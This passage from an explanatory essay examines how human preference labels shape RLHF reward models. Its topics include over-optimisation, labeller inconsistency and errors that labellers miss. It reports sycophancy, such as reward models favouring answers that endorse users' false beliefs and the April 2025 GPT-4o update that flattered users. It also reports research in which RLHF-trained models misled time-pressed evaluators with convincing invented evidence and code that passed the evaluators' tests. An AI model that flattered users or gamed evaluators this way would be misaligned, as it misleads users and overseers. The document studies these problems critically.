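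More labels on the same answers won't supply information those answers lack. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) makes the general point that a fixed dataset's coverage limits what a developer can learn from it. A developer who wants the score to track accuracy needs pairs of answers that differ in accuracy but are similar in style.

### When the policy moves away from its comparisons

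Training against a reward model makes the coverage problem worse because the policy's answers become less like the ones in the dataset, which usually come from the policy before training. The score may keep rising while people's opinion of the answers levels off or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even unlimited labels on the original answers wouldn't produce the best reward model for the answers the policy writes later. They assume that the reward model is too simple to reproduce human judgement everywhere, so fitting it produces the best approximation for the answers in the dataset, while a different approximation would be better for the later ones. Munos and colleagues have a similar result, but here the error may come from the limits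 of the reward model instead of from labellers whose choices don't fit the formula.

The paper illustrates the argument with a small artificial task in which the policy picks a point on a plane. The true reward rises and falls in waves across the plane, and the reward model is a very small neural network. It ranks points accurately where the policy starts, but its accuracy soon drops as the policy moves. The policy's true reward first improves and then gets worse.

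The KL penalty slows this process but also limits how much the policy can improve, so developers have looked for ways to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that uses the existing preference labels to adapt the reward model to the policy's latest answers during training. The paper reports faster training and better results on a separate evaluation set.

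### Fresh labels or older data?

The most direct remedy is to collect new labels on the current policy's answers. In the antibiotics example, suppose the original policy writes A, B and C equally often. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, the best policy after the first round writes B 94% of the time and C only about once in 20,000 answers. When labellers compare the new policy's answers, nearly every informative pair is A against B. A wins 60% of these, so a reward model trained only on the new labels ranks A first. If the original policy is then trained against this reward model, it writes A about 98% of the time.

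But the new labels contain almost no information about C. A developer who discards the old labels loses the evidence that people prefer B to C, and curt answers could return if the new reward model happens to score them highly.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated rounds of this kind, using a larger reward model in place of human labellers. Over-optimisation shrank from one round to the next, but the improvement started to level off after three rounds, and over-optimisation never disappeared. Restarting each round from the base policy was most reliable, although it left less room for optimisation.

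Collecting fresh labels as the model changes can also greatly reduce the number a developer needs. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, using a nine-billion-parameter version of the Gemma language model. In their baseline, the model's starting version wrote all the answers for labelling. In their main method, the current version wrote 16 answers to each prompt, a simulated labeller compared two of them, and the researchers updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. The main method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the baseline's performance with 200,000.

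Besides using current answers, the researchers chose the two answers about which 100 versions of the reward model's final layers disagreed most. For a question about whether a comment was positive or negative, such a pair might be "positive" and "Neutral", since comparing "Positive" with "Positive sentiment" would teach the model very little. They also adjusted the training rule to stop performance from collapsing. Methods that used current answers without choosing pairs by uncertainty still did much better than the baseline, so the gain doesn't come entirely from selecting pairs. Extrapolating from their curves, the researchers also predict that a million labels would be as effective as a billion.

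The simulated labeller is a more serious limitation for the question of sampling. It was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro that made its choices according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so its win rates always fitted a single set of scores and the conflict among A, B and C couldn't arise. Choosing pairs by uncertainty makes some pairings more common than others. With human labellers whose choices don't fit the formula, this would change the scores that the labels support, and the experiment can't show whether the change would be an improvement.

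Experiments with DPO, which trains the policy directly on preference labels, give more mixed results. *CroCo* (2026), which tested preference training across languages, found that training on a model's own answers worked better in 10 of 14 settings for EuroLLM-9B and in 11 of 14 for the smaller aya-3B. When the researchers trained EuroLLM-9B on aya-3B's answers instead, it improved by at most 1.7 points over its starting level, and often not at all. They attribute this to the source of the answers rather than their quality. But aya-3B is about a third the size of EuroLLM-9B, so a difference in quality is hard to rule out from this comparison alone.

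In some other experiments, training on another model's answers worked better than training on the model's own. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a version of Mistral with little previous instruction training improved more on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general requests, when trained on answers from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than when trained on its own. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already had instruction training, did better with their own answers. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that training Phi-2, a small model, on its own answers lowered its performance. The paper concludes that the mismatch between old answers and the current policy isn't the only factor, and may not be the main one.

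Coverage could explain much of this pattern. If a weak model rarely writes a good answer, labels on its own answers can only show which of its mistakes is less bad. A stronger model's answers provide examples of good ones. Once the policy can write good answers itself, comparisons between the answers it is likely to give are more useful.

The type of task may matter too. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) kept the training method fixed and varied only the source of the answers. It reports that a model's own answers helped mostly on tasks with an objectively correct result, such as mathematics, and made little difference on open-ended tasks, such as creative writing. These experiments measured the performance of the trained policies, not the accuracy of the learned scores, so they are only indirect evidence about the reward model.

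### Reweighting the old labels

New labels cost money, so Ackermann and colleagues tried to reuse old ones. They retrain the reward model with more weight on comparisons between answers that the current policy is likely to write. In theory, the weight of a pair is the probability that the current policy writes both answers, divided by the probability that the original policy does. In the antibiotics example, if the current policy has almost stopped writing C, comparisons with C would get almost no weight, and A would move above B without any new labels.

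The team tested the method on Reddit summaries and a chatbot task, using a large reward model both to supply the labels and to evaluate the results. The table shows how often the reward model rated the trained model's answer above a reference answer, before and after the team added two rounds of retraining with weights.

| Task and model | Standard method | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
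| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Every model improved, but the weights may not be the main reason. After each retraining, the team also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, the standard method scored 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Changing the penalty without retraining the reward model gave 67.5%, about two thirds of the improvement. Only the first row of the table averages several runs, so small differences could be due to chance.

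The weights were also nearly equal. Exact weights can vary so much that a few comparisons dominate the fit, so Ackermann and colleagues flattened them by raising them to the power 0.001. A pair with a million times the exact weight of another then counts only about 1.4% more. Such small adjustments seem unlikely to correct a large mismatch. The experiments also don't clearly separate the effect of the weights from the effect of retraining.

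Even exact weights can't make up for answers missing from the dataset. The method formally requires that the original policy could have written any answer the current one writes. Language models meet this condition because they give every possible text some probability, however tiny. But if the original policy would write an answer only once in a billion attempts, the old dataset almost certainly doesn't contain it, so there is no label to reweight.

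### Models that compare two answers directly

Munos and colleagues propose dropping the single score. Their preference model takes the prompt and both answers as input and predicts the chance that a labeller will choose the first. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the best prediction for each pair is the share of labellers who choose the first answer, regardless of how often the pair appears in the data. In the antibiotics example, the model would learn 60%, 90% and 50% from any mix that includes all three pairs, and a developer could add later rounds of labels without starting again.

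The advantage is smaller in practice. Munos and colleagues note that with limited data or an approximate model, a preference model's predictions will still be better for the kinds of pairs that appear often. They expect a preference model to be much less sensitive to sampling than a reward model, but their experiments don't measure this. Like a reward model, a preference model also has to extrapolate to answers that no labeller has seen.

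The developer then needs a rule for turning pairwise predictions into a policy. There may be no best answer, because a group's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's are consistent. Suppose three labellers rank three answers from best to worst. The first ranks them x, y, z, the second y, z, x, and the third z, x, y. Two of the three labellers prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x.

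Munos and colleagues use the game theory idea of a Nash equilibrium to look for a policy that wins, on average, at least half its comparisons against any other policy. When preferences form a circle, this policy mixes the answers, so it responds to the same question differently on different occasions. That may be a fair way to handle differing tastes in poetry, but it would be a strange way to answer a medical question.

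The team tried the approach on summaries, with another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. It picked the best Nash-trained model's summary over one from a model trained with ordinary RLHF 59.8% of the time. The researchers say this isn't a fair test of the two approaches, because they didn't try to find the best settings for each method, and the preference model and the reward model may have differed in quality.

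For the antibiotics question, always writing A is an equilibrium, because A beats B and ties with C. Writing C up to a fifth of the time and A otherwise is also an equilibrium, but no equilibrium includes B. Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty, which leaves exactly one equilibrium. But A's success still depends on the 60% of labellers who preferred it to B. If enough labellers had missed B's error that B won 60% of those comparisons instead, the only equilibrium without the penalty would be always writing B.

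## Do labellers have the preferences that the labels record?

The antibiotics calculations assumed that 60% of labellers prefer the plain, correct answer to the polished one with the error. A dataset of labels shows only that 60% chose it when asked. Some may have had no preference and picked an answer to finish the task. Others may have formed a preference only when asked, and might have formed a different one if the question had been asked differently. Social scientists have studied both problems since the 1960s, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers who train on preference labels have largely neglected them.

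### Answers without opinions

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, many people switched sides between interviews, yet the overall share on each side hardly moved. Answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart, whereas they should have matched less well if people had been gradually changing their minds. Converse proposed that some people held a fixed opinion and everyone else picked a side at random each time. He later called these random answers non-attitudes.

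His model is extreme, since it leaves no room for weak or wavering opinions, but it could fit the data. It also shows why asking twice is a weak check. Someone who answers a two-way question at random will give the same answer twice half the time. If 40% of labellers choose at random, repeating the question once catches half of them, and the other half, 20% of all labellers, look reliable.

### Preferences formed while answering

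People can also take a question seriously and still have no settled preference about it. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 students pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each.

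Someone who prefers the safe bet to the long shot should ask a higher price to sell it. But 127 of the 173 students asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. They had felt as strongly about these choices as about the choices that matched their prices.

Carelessness can't explain the pattern. If students had one underlying preference for each pair and made mistakes equally often in both tasks, reversals in either direction would be equally common. But in 42.5% of responses, students chose the safe bet and priced the long shot higher, while in only 3.1% they did the opposite. Different error rates for the two tasks can't explain the pattern either. If p is the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet, the observed responses would require p(1 − p) = 0.295, but p(1 − p) is never above 0.25.

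Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. That inflates the price of the long shot. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so they give the odds more weight.

People still reversed their preferences when they played for real money and had careful instructions. In a further experiment, 14 students considered every choice and price three times before playing the bets, and 11 of them still reversed at least once. In an interview transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic published, one student chose the safe bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Repeating only the choice or only the pricing would not have revealed this reversal, because within each task he ranked the same bet higher every time.

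Economists tried hard to eliminate the effect. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995), a review of this research, reports that it eventually disappeared in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic concludes that people often construct preferences while answering instead of recalling ones they already have. Labelling rarely has such penalties, so a labeller could well choose one chatbot answer over another and then rate the rejected one higher. It is unclear how often this happens. In the data from Wang and colleagues, choices and helpfulness ratings matched closely, but labellers gave both in a single task, which may have made them more consistent.

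### Repeated ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar instability in two sets of ratings collected for AI research. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings from 1,500 people who talked to 21 language models and scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They had no guidelines on what made a reply good, and they never saw the number from 1 to 100 that the software recorded. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains ratings from 100 people who scored 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for help with child trafficking marked the top.

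Ghafouri and colleagues measured the similarity of prompts by turning each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They paired prompts that the same person had rated if their similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM, or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. By this test, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

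Both rates include pairs that people had good reason to score differently. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical replies. The 673 PluriHarms observations come from just seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that four of those pairs differed in harm.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, but this figure needs more caution. It seems to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs that were probably matched on their prompts but not on their replies. Since PRISM participants saw up to four models' replies to one opening prompt, much of this "inconsistency" may be people liking one reply better than another.

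### From "Hello" to nuclear reactors

The strictest test used only cases where the prompt, the reply and the model were identical. That left 44 pairs of conflicting scores. One participant wrote "Hello", received "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and rated this exchange 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

The researchers sorted the 44 cases by hand. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, including the greeting, because they could think of no preference that would explain the scores. They attributed 14 to constructed preferences, since a neutral reply about West can seem either balanced or evasive. Another four looked like mistakes, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the prompt, and one seemed to reflect a real but unsettled opinion. The link between greetings and non-attitudes, which the researchers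 present as support for their categories, is weak support because they used the type of content to assign those categories.

The cases don't show how often people score inconsistently either, because the paper doesn't report how many identical exchanges they scored consistently. In some cases, a person may have scored two identical replies on the same screen rather than at different times. After the opening turn, PRISM shows two replies from the same model side by side, and none of the listed filters removes such duplicates. The conversation before the exchange could also have differed, which might change how good a polite "You're welcome" seems.

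In PluriHarms, the researchers judged that three of the seven pairs made the same request in different words. Across these pairs, 16.7% of the 281 observations differed by more than 30 points, and 70.8% differed by no more than 15.

| Subject of both prompts | Average harm ratings | Within 15 points | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 89.0% | 5.0% |
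| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 63.3% | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 58.2% | 24.2% |

One person rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. A considered view of harm is unlikely to justify so large a gap, but it could justify a smaller one. Li, Mire and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two of them. Prompts as similar as these probably come from the same original, so they may have been designed to differ in harm. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

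These ratings also differ from the labels that train most reward models, which record a choice between two answers. If a labeller in a bad mood marks both answers down by 30 points, the ratings change but the preference label doesn't. So we can't infer from unstable ratings how often people would reverse their choices.

### The harm verdicts that flipped

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing inconsistent labellers reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. For this claim, they used a different measure of inconsistency. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by how much the person's ratings varied within random sets of prompts. People with ratios below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than people with ratios above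 it.

A high ratio isn't necessarily a fault. Among prompts about self-harm, a labeller who distinguishes questions about avoiding risks from requests for methods will look less consistent than one who rates them all as dangerous, even if the first would give exactly the same ratings a month later. The 13-point difference may therefore partly reflect two ways of judging harm.

The researchers measured the flips by repeatedly drawing five people and taking a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of people instead of from everyone, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. If the total is all 150 prompts, removing the less consistent half flipped 11.3% of the verdicts, and the published 18.6% appears to add the two counts. Even 11.3% would matter to a developer who relies on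 small panels. But the researchers didn't retrain a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they say it's an open question whether filtering would improve one.

### Consistent labellers who mean different things

Suppose one labeller takes "helpful" to mean informative, and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. They choose differently between the short, accurate answer about antibiotics and the kinder one with the false claim. Each makes the same choice when asked again a month later, so both pass every repeat test and have stable preferences, even though they are answering different questions.

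When the same item measures different things in different people, researchers who study psychological tests call this measurement non-invariance. It matters here because the right response to disagreement between labellers depends on its cause. If labellers understand "helpful" in the same way but disagree about which answer is better, a developer might offer different users different chatbots. If they understand the word differently, the developer should first clarify the instructions. Röttger and colleagues found that this can greatly increase agreement when people label hate speech.

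Ghafouri and colleagues suggest detecting the problem by interviewing labellers about how they understood the criteria, or by looking for items that groups of people answer differently even though they otherwise score alike on the quality being measured. Neither method is possible with a dataset that contains only prompts and the preferred and rejected responses.

### Averaging, attention and better statistics

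Purely random choices largely average out. If 40% of labellers toss a coin and the rest favour one answer by 80 to 20, that answer still gets 68% of the labels, although its Bradley–Terry lead shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. The two prompts about finding weaknesses in an app also support this, because more than a fifth of people scored them very differently, but their average scores were only 1.1 points apart.

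Averaging fails when people without a preference tend to choose the same answer. If the 40% without a preference pick the longer answer four times out of five, and the rest favour the shorter one by 60 to 40, the shorter answer gets only 44% of the labels. The reactor prompts may be a real example, since their averages differed by 14.9 points, though one of them may really have been more harmful. Preference reversals are a clearer problem for averaging, because collecting more prices and choices would only make a researcher more certain of two conflicting rankings.

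Inattention is a better explanation for some of the evidence than Ghafouri and colleagues allow. They say that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, but they don't show the analysis. They also found that age, education, politics and similar traits barely predicted inconsistency, and that there was no separate group of bad labellers. Both findings are compatible with everyone's attention wandering now and then, which could easily happen when rating 150 prompts. But inattention can't explain the betting experiments, where students reversed their preferences after three careful rounds with money at stake.

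Richer statistical models can correct for some of these problems, for example by estimating how reliable each labeller is, but they are limited by the data. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such models aren't suited to errors that lean in one direction, which seems too strong, because a model can easily allow for someone who rates everything 13 points lower than others do. But if each labeller sees each pair once, in one order and with one wording, a random choice and a firm preference can produce identical records. Models can correct for order or wording only if somebody varied them. The researchers estimate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-label job would add $250 to a $5,000 budget, so at least some of the missing information is cheap to collect.

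### When labels record stable preferences

Labels are most likely to record stable preferences when labellers understand the criterion in the same way, already have a basis for judging, and see answers that clearly differ in quality. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many labelling tasks probably meet these conditions. They are most doubtful about contested values, and about greetings and routine replies that give people almost nothing to prefer. Developers can be more confident in the labels if they check that choices stay the same after a delay or a change in wording or order, and that they predict what people choose later. Kinder (2006), in *Belief systems today*, similarly argues that researchers who study non-attitudes should pay at least as much attention to attitudes held with conviction.

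*PRISM-X* (2026) reports that people who didn't know which model they were using consistently preferred models trained on PRISM's ratings. The ratings were therefore probably not mostly random, since training on random ratings would be unlikely to produce models that people liked better. But people made these judgements soon after reading a reply. The same training amplified sycophancy and relationship-seeking, so someone could have a stable preference for the trained model's replies and still be worse off after months of using it.

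## What do labels measure when labellers are asked which answer is correct?

A labeller can have a settled preference for a false answer. Suppose a developer tries to prevent this by telling her to choose whichever answer about antibiotics and colds is correct. She has two minutes and can't search the web. The kinder answer's claim about antibiotics is false, but she may believe it, perhaps because a doctor once prescribed her antibiotics for a cold. Or she may start with no opinion and decide that the answer is probably right because it is fluent and specific. With an hour and a medical reference book, she might have chosen the other answer.

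Her label measures which answer seemed correct to her in those two minutes with the tools she had, so it depends on the facts only as far as she knew them or could check them.

Suppose labellers who find the error always choose the accurate answer. Those who miss it judge by style, and 80% of them choose the kinder answer.

| Labellers who find the error | Comparisons the accurate answer wins | Its score minus the kinder answer's |
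|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | −0.94 |
| 25% | 40% | −0.41 |
| 37.5% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 80% | 1.39 |

If only a quarter of labellers find the error in an answer, collecting more labels won't correct the ranking, just as a majority vote won't correct a misconception that most voters share. The ranking changes only if a larger share of labellers find the error.

### Errors that labellers miss or overlook

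Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how much errors affect people's overall opinion of a text. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them from language models. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Another group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error, such as false statements, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusals lowered it most, and much more than factual errors or misstatements of the source material did.

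Labellers may not have minded factual errors much, or may not have noticed them. The second group agreed least about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and most about refusals (0.94). Unreliable error reports make a regression underestimate an error's effect, so the low weight on factual errors doesn't prove that people were indifferent to them. But if nobody notices an error, it can't lower the rating, and a reward model trained on such ratings won't learn to penalise it.

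Asking directly about factual errors didn't fully solve the problem. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed labellers a text that a model had written for a different request. A description of a kettle is just as accurate under a request for a description of a toaster, and the researchers had told labellers to judge facts regardless of the request. Labellers still reported more factual errors in the misplaced texts, probably because they had formed a low opinion of the whole text and it influenced their answer about the facts.

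Confident wording had the opposite effect. In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, then checked a sample of the texts for factual errors. Crowdworkers reported fewer errors than the researchers found, and the gap was larger for assertive texts and smaller for cautious ones. Crowdworkers also reported more errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers admit that their own ratings weren't strictly unbiased, and they had predicted the effect of assertiveness, so independent experts would have provided a better comparison.

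Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings, at 0.68. This doesn't show that confident wording raised the ratings, because better texts may sound more confident. But if labellers reward confidence and miss errors because of it, a reward model could learn to score a confident wrong answer above a hesitant correct one.

### Answers that agree with the user

Language models also tend to endorse a user's beliefs, even false ones, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for its source in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of labellers' choices in new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter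 reward model trained on the same data.

With everything else equal, no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Labellers favoured responses that agreed with the user, and agreement was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. They also favoured responses that GPT-4 judged truthful, but GPT-4 could have missed the same errors as the labellers.

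Sharma and colleagues then tested cases where a truthful response had to disagree with the user. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. The reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's chatbot at the time, scored a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the false response, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the false response higher 45% of the time.

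Crowdworkers also compared the false responses with the explained corrections, with five judging each pair. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They weren't the users who held the misconceptions, so they had no personal reason to enjoy a response that agreed with the user. They also had no internet access, and sometimes probably couldn't tell which response was right.

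These rates don't show how often sycophantic answers win in ordinary data. For each misconception, the researchers generated 4,096 false responses and used a reward model to pick the best one, so the judges saw unusually convincing arguments. The bare corrections also gave no explanation, so the 95% figure partly reflects a preference for answers with one.

In another test, the researchers put a user's request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation, and the same reward model selected fewer sycophantic responses. The model had evidently learned something about truthfulness that its scores without the request didn't fully reflect.

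### How training enlarges a small advantage

Suppose an answer that agrees with the user wins 56% of comparisons with an otherwise equal answer that corrects them. This is about the largest effect Sharma and colleagues found for any feature. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.24. But with a KL penalty of strength 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 11. A model that endorsed a user's false belief in 20% of its answers before training would endorse it in 74% afterward.

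Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general result. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. For the best policy, using the KL penalty β from earlier:

new rate of agreement − old rate = Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / average of e^(r/β)

The covariance and the average are both over answers from the model before training. Agreement therefore becomes more common if agreeing answers tend to have high values of e^(r/β). Training changes the agreement rate little if the original model almost never agrees with the false belief, because A then hardly varies. If the model in the example above had agreed 1% of the time before training, it would agree about 10% of the time afterwards, instead of 74%.

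Weak training pressure increases agreement only if agreeing answers have a higher average score than correcting ones. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, this depends on the average log odds that labellers prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one. Training may therefore not increase agreement even if labellers tend to prefer it in most pairs. For example, if they choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, the average log odds are slightly negative. Under stronger pressure, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can still cause training to increase agreement.

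Shapira and colleagues also measured the scores that public reward models gave to 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question in a set with known answers. Agreeing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from more candidates made agreement more common on these prompts and less common on the rest. The experiment didn't trace the scores to particular labels, and because the models that wrote the answers were instructed to agree or correct, the two sets of answers may also have differed in quality.

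Labellers might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared misconceptions matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, since that person would then be favouring their own beliefs. This was the arrangement in the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, where workers wrote the prompts and labelled the answers. For InstructGPT, most prompts came from customers, and other people labelled the answers. Nobody seems to have tested the conjecture by giving the same answers to both kinds of labeller.

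The paper also proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses a false belief. To apply the penalty, a developer has to know which beliefs are false, and the preference labels don't provide that information.

Preference labels may not be the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but every version with later training did. That later training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so the result doesn't show that preferences caused this. The definition of sycophancy also matters. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found five main ways of measuring it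 in the literature, and no research on whether people perceive model responses as sycophantic.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

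The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". This was an early assessment, and the company didn't publish an experiment that separated the effects of these changes. OpenAI also said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

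A thumbs-up is even weaker evidence of truth than a labeller's choice. Nobody asks users to judge correctness, and they wrote the prompts themselves, so their ratings may favour what they already believed. But the ratings are still useful, because OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness, because they relied on the kind of feedback that had helped cause the problem. A small group of users tried the update, and the results suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision.

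### Can approval rise while correctness stays the same?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge models' answers and programs from before and after RLHF, and compared those judgements with an answer key. In the reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of several thousand words and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another small model wrote a program. They recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program, and paid them more for correct judgements. Readers had three minutes, which isn't enough to read the whole passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

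| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong output approved before RLHF | Wrong output approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, earlier judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. After RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it usually failed the evaluators' first test. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF,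 so lack of effort doesn't explain the evaluators' mistakes.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what this shows about ordinary RLHF in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The language model received only a short extract, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question, according to GPT-4o. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could only score how convincing its argument sounded. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

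Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with general chatbot preferences, using full passages, a newer language model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, it learned little. They didn't repeat the human evaluations, the programming experiment or the other reading experiment.

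The original evaluators did approve more wrong answers, so a model trained in this way can mislead people who have little time. It is much less clear how often ordinary training produces such a model. The repeated experiment also provides evidence in favour of preference labels, because a reward model trained on general preferences, with no answer key, helped a language model become more accurate once both models could see the passage.

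### When labels do track the truth

InstructGPT offers further evidence that training on human judgements can make a model more truthful. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the text supplied, Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 invented information in 41% of answers and InstructGPT in 21%. InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that tend to draw out false answers. InstructGPT improved on both measures even though labellers had put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data.

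Preference labels can't explain all of the improvement, because InstructGPT was also trained to imitate answers that labellers had written. But the improvement on summaries is unsurprising, because a labeller can check a summary for invented names or dates against the source text without knowing anything else about the subject. Spotting the same kind of mistake in an answer about antibiotics requires medical knowledge or a search.

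Labels are more likely to be correct when labellers know the subject, have a reliable source or have time to check, and each of these can partly make up for a lack of the others. A doctor may need only a few seconds to reject the false claim about colds, while a careful layperson with a good reference might take ten minutes. The reading task's answer key came from three to five people per question. They made the same kind of judgement as the evaluators who did so badly, but had no time limit and could read the passage.

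Better conditions cost more for each label. Checking can still be worth the money if the main problem is errors that most labellers miss.

### Replacing the labeller with a checker

For some tasks, a computer can check answers, so a developer doesn't need to ask people which one seems correct. The computer can run a program against tests, verify each step of a formal proof, or compare a final answer with a key. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes mathematics in *AI in math* as one of the clearest tests of AI reasoning because computers can verify answers automatically.

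Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward model may be predicting labellers' choices perfectly even when it gives a false answer a high score, whereas a checker that rewards a false answer is faulty.

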